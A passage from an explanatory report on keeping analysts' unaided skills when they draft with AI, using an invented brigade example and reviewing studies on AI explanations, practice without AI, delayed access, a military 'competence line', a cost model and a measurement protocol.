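| Answer and explanation, after the person's own attempt | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs helped at the time, but only the explanation without an answer taught people more than a bare "right" or "wrong" did. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with new participants and got the same result. They had also expected people to learn from attempting an answer first. People didn't, possibly because they accepted or rejected the AI's answer without working through the explanation. Someone who gets only the fact about avocados has to work out which meal is the answer.

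The evidence is limited because the AI was always right, the answers had no consequences, and the final questions came within minutes. The screen also drew attention to the explanation in one design and to the answer in the others, which may explain part of the difference.

A study that Trattner describes randomly assigned 552 American adults to different ways of judging health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict first. Another saw the evidence and had to record a judgment before the verdict appeared. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged new claims without the AI. Those who had recorded their own judgment first did no better than those who had seen the verdict first. If anything, they did slightly worse, by roughly the difference between 70 and 65 percent correct, though chance could explain that.

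These results don't contradict the evidence that producing something teaches more than reading it. Gajos and Mamykina's participants also learned well when they answered alone and then found out whether they were right and why. A lieutenant who writes a summary and then reads the model's version makes an attempt and gets a second opinion, but isn't told which is correct. The captain would provide that feedback by commenting on the summary.

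In the example of the invented brigade, the model might explain that regiments of this type own very few bridging trucks, without recommending a conclusion, and leave the lieutenant to decide what one at the ford means. This takes little time because the model still does the searching, and it resembles the hints that protected Bastani's students. But the explanation could be fabricated, like the 340-kilometre drive from the garrison, and an experiment with an infallible AI can't show what would happen then. A lieutenant with a general-purpose chatbot can also just ask for the conclusion.

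### Scheduled work without AI

In a letter about the Polish colonoscopy study, Levartovsky and Kopylov proposed regular sessions in which trainees work without AI, and formal tests of competence. Van de Sande and colleagues wanted similar practice for all staff, either in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of how well people perform with and without AI. No trial has tested either proposal, and Budzyń and colleagues wanted to confirm the loss of skill before anyone developed remedies.

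Tsim and colleagues consider deskilling the easiest of the three harms to treat in principle, because the learner can resume the practice that AI displaced. A lieutenant who never learned the skill would need teaching as well as practice.

Aviation has the longest experience with advice to practice unaided skills. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recount that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged, but did not require, airlines to include manual flying in training and ordinary flights. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient and was poorly placed to know how often they flew by hand. Without a record of how much pilots practiced, no one can tell whether the guidance worked.

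An American airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and one who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take a practical test every year. Only the reactor rules, as Gan and Gan describe them, require both a minimum amount of practice and a test of whether people can still do the job.

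The best evidence for requiring recent practice is a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total experience did. This finding is a correlation, and it concerns only aircraft handling. Pilots in a separate study by Casner had kept most of their handling skill but lost track of where they were. A rule that counts landings could therefore preserve the wrong skill. A brigade would have the same problem if it made lieutenants type up by hand a summary of analysis the model had already done.

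Gan and Gan also explain why a sensible organisation might let practice lapse. The better an automated checker is, the less a skilled person adds while it is working, and the harder it is to justify the cost of keeping people skilled. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker keeps up no routine practice. It catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, but its staff catch only 21.5 percent when the checker fails. The organisation with the weakest checker catches 86.8 percent in normal times and 75 percent after a failure.

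These figures are invented, but the mechanism would apply to a commander who sees fewer errors with each new model and cancels the mornings set aside for work without AI. The staff Gan and Gan describe at least know when the checker has failed and can start retraining, whereas nothing alerts a reviewer to a fabrication.

### Delaying access until trainees meet a standard

Casner's advice assumed that pilots had mastered manual flying before they began to rely on automation. A unit could meet the same condition by giving a lieutenant access to the model only after he or she has written, say, ten acceptable summaries in a row without it.

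*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a European position statement by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues published online in December 2025, states that clinicians need basic competency in standard procedures before they use AI. In the vote on this statement, 93 percent agreed. But the curriculum makes no recommendation on whether trainees should be introduced to AI at the very start or after learning the basics, because there is too little evidence. Its statements are expert opinion, and Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no study directly supports the need for basic skills. Kopylov also co-signed the letter proposing AI-off sessions, so the letter and the curriculum are not fully independent.

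The curriculum's most practical advice is to record detection rates before, during and after AI is introduced. It also suggests that a hospital might need a period without AI afterwards to see what its doctors can still do. A brigade that has already adopted GenAI.mil can no longer measure its lieutenants' skill from before they used it, but it could still test new arrivals in their first week.

Research on worked examples supports giving beginners help early, whereas delaying access to AI gives them the least support when they know the least. A course can delay access and still use worked examples, because a lieutenant without the model can study summaries that an experienced officer has corrected. The Navy's restored classroom course for new officers also taught them before they started the job. No trial seems to have compared early with late access to AI for people learning to write analysis.

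### The competence line and other military proposals

The most developed military proposal is in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid, 2026), an essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point. Reid argues that the Army needs to draw a "competence line". Leaders would decide which tasks to give to machines, which to give to people and machines working together, and "which competencies soldiers must retain without machine assistance". Commanders would then train and assess soldiers against those decisions.

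For the brigade's summary, the model might do the formatting, and a lieutenant and the model might search for background together. The lieutenant would have to be able to compare the times of the reports and judge, without any help, when the enemy will cross. Dividing the work this way forces a commander to name specific skills, which an instruction to "use AI responsibly" does not.

It is hard to tell which chores teach something and which a machine could take over, so a commander would have to guess. The lieutenant learned how few bridging trucks a regiment has by looking them up, a task that seems suitable for a machine. Reid reports no test of the idea.

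The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* calls for training leaders in what to do when AI fails. It compares AI to the M16 rifle, which jammed in firefights after soldiers received it with little training and no cleaning kits. AI errors are harder to notice than a jammed rifle, however, because a false sentence in a draft looks like any other.

The same difference limits the comparison with map reading. Sampson (2026), in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy*, reports that the Army is putting new emphasis on basic skills because soldiers may lose GPS and radio in a future war. This shows that an army will spend time on a skill that technology has mostly replaced, but it does so to prepare soldiers to work without that technology.

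No armed force or staff college seems to have published a rule requiring officers to write a set share of their estimates or summaries without AI. The US Army War College's oral exam requires students to reason aloud without help, but they take it only once, during their studies. Officers who want their units to draft regularly without AI would have to write their own rule.

### An example: four summaries in twenty

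Suppose a junior analyst writes 20 summaries a month, and the unit requires four of them to be written without AI. If each of those takes three hours longer than one drafted with AI, the requirement adds 12 hours a month, or 7.5 percent of a 160-hour working month. The analyst then writes 48 unaided summaries a year, compared with 240 before AI drafting.

It is very uncertain how much skill this would preserve. Under the rule that Catrinescu took from Caosun and Aral, a person's skill settles at the share of work they do unaided, here 20 percent of their potential. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, are more optimistic. In their simulations, requiring 20 percent of work to be unaided left people with 92 percent more capability than they would otherwise have had. Their basic equation, with skill running from 0 to 1, is:

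change in skill = α × (skill + 0.01) × (1 − skill) × share done unaided − β × skill × share given to AI

Here α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. If the analyst keeps giving 80 percent of the work to AI and forgets a tenth as fast as they learn, the equation implies that skill settles at about 0.61. If they forget a quarter as fast as they learn, it settles at about 0.10. Depending on how fast the analyst forgets, the same four summaries could preserve most of the skill or almost none.

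Existing data can't settle which is closer. Park and colleagues estimated forgetting in four fields, using one figure per field. In aviation, they treated a 38 percent failure rate among pilots as a 38 percent loss of skill, assuming that nearly all of the pilots would once have passed. In their equation, people who know very little learn slowly, so it predicts that unaided practice protects an old skill better than it builds a new one. Such practice would then do less to prevent never-skilling, but this prediction follows from the equation's form rather than from any study of beginners.

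The commander benefits later, when the analyst reviews other people's drafts. Suppose the analyst follows the rule for four years, which takes 576 hours, and then reviews 1,000 drafts a year for another four. At a 5 percent fabrication rate, a reviewer who did as well as Dratsch's very experienced radiologists would catch 13 more fabrications a year than one who did as badly as the inexperienced ones. The table shows the benefit of those hours if unaided practice closes part of that gap.

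| Fabrication rate | Share of the gap closed | Extra fabrications caught in four years | Hours of practice per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Half | 26 | 22 |
| 5% | A quarter | 13 | 44 |
| 1% | A quarter | 2.6 | 222 |

Spending 44 hours to catch one false statement is worthwhile if the statement would have sent a patrol to the wrong wood, but not if it only misspelled a village's name. The unit could instead use the 12 hours a month to trace claims to their sources, which would allow 36 minutes for each of the 20 summaries. This would immediately catch errors like the sixteen vehicles, but would be less effective against errors that no source contradicts.

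A unit could make this training more likely to work with little extra time. Having a captain spend half an hour correcting each unaided summary would add two hours a month and give analysts the explanation that Gajos and Mamykina's participants needed. The unit should also pick the four mornings, because analysts would probably pick quiet ones. Someone else can run the model on the same reports so that the S-2 can send the commander the better summary.

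The rule would have to hold up in busy months. Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping programmers from using AI for half an hour, and an analyst with a 07:00 deadline has a stronger motive to use it. If an analyst secretly has the model write one of the four summaries, the unit loses a quarter of the practice without knowing it.

### Measuring whether a method works

The quality of an analyst's AI-assisted summaries won't show whether these training methods are preserving unaided skill. When Wu and colleagues gave logic puzzles to graduates, those who used AI solved 0.22 more items a minute with it, or about 6 percent more, than they later did alone.

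Trattner proposes a protocol that measures what people keep. Everyone first takes a test without AI. Researchers then randomly assign people to four groups:

- people who see the AI's answer before making their own judgment
- people who see the evidence and make a judgment before the AI's answer appears
- people who practise without AI
- people who spend the same time on something unrelated

One to two weeks later, everyone judges new material without AI. The material has to be new because people might otherwise just remember the old answers.

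The protocol produces two numbers. One is the lasting effect of practising with AI:

transfer effect = later unaided score after practice with AI − later unaided score in a comparison group

The other is what the tool adds at the moment, which Trattner measures straight after practice by randomly giving people the AI on some items and not on others:

tool-removal cost = score with the AI available − score with it unavailable

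In Trattner's invented example, people who practised with AI and people who practised without it both later score 70 percent working alone, while people who did not practise score 60. The transfer effect of practising with AI is therefore zero compared with unaided practice and 10 points compared with no practice. Suppose scores also drop 20 points when the AI is removed. A commander who saw only that drop might conclude that AI had damaged the analysts' skills, even though they had learned as much as they would have by practising without it. A small drop when the AI is removed can also be followed by a large deficit later.

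The 552-person study shows how easily the immediate measure can mislead. Everyone who used the AI had it for the first four test items but not for the last four. Accuracy fell by 19 points in one group and 28 in the other, but fatigue may have contributed to the drop. Randomly assigning the AI to individual items would have separated the effect of losing it from the effect of fatigue.

A result of "no significant difference" would not show that a method is harmless, especially in a small unit. Trattner therefore wants researchers to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and to call two methods equivalent only if the data rule out anything larger. For example, if a loss of five points matters, a result compatible with a loss of eight does not establish whether the methods are equivalent.

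Armies can order people to attend the later test, but they also post people elsewhere. If a fifth of each group has left by then, researchers need to recruit 25 percent more people than they want to test. They also need to check whether the weaker analysts were the ones who left. For a skill that officers must keep for years, Trattner recommends further tests well after the second week, because a result at that point is weak evidence of what a lieutenant will remember as a captain.
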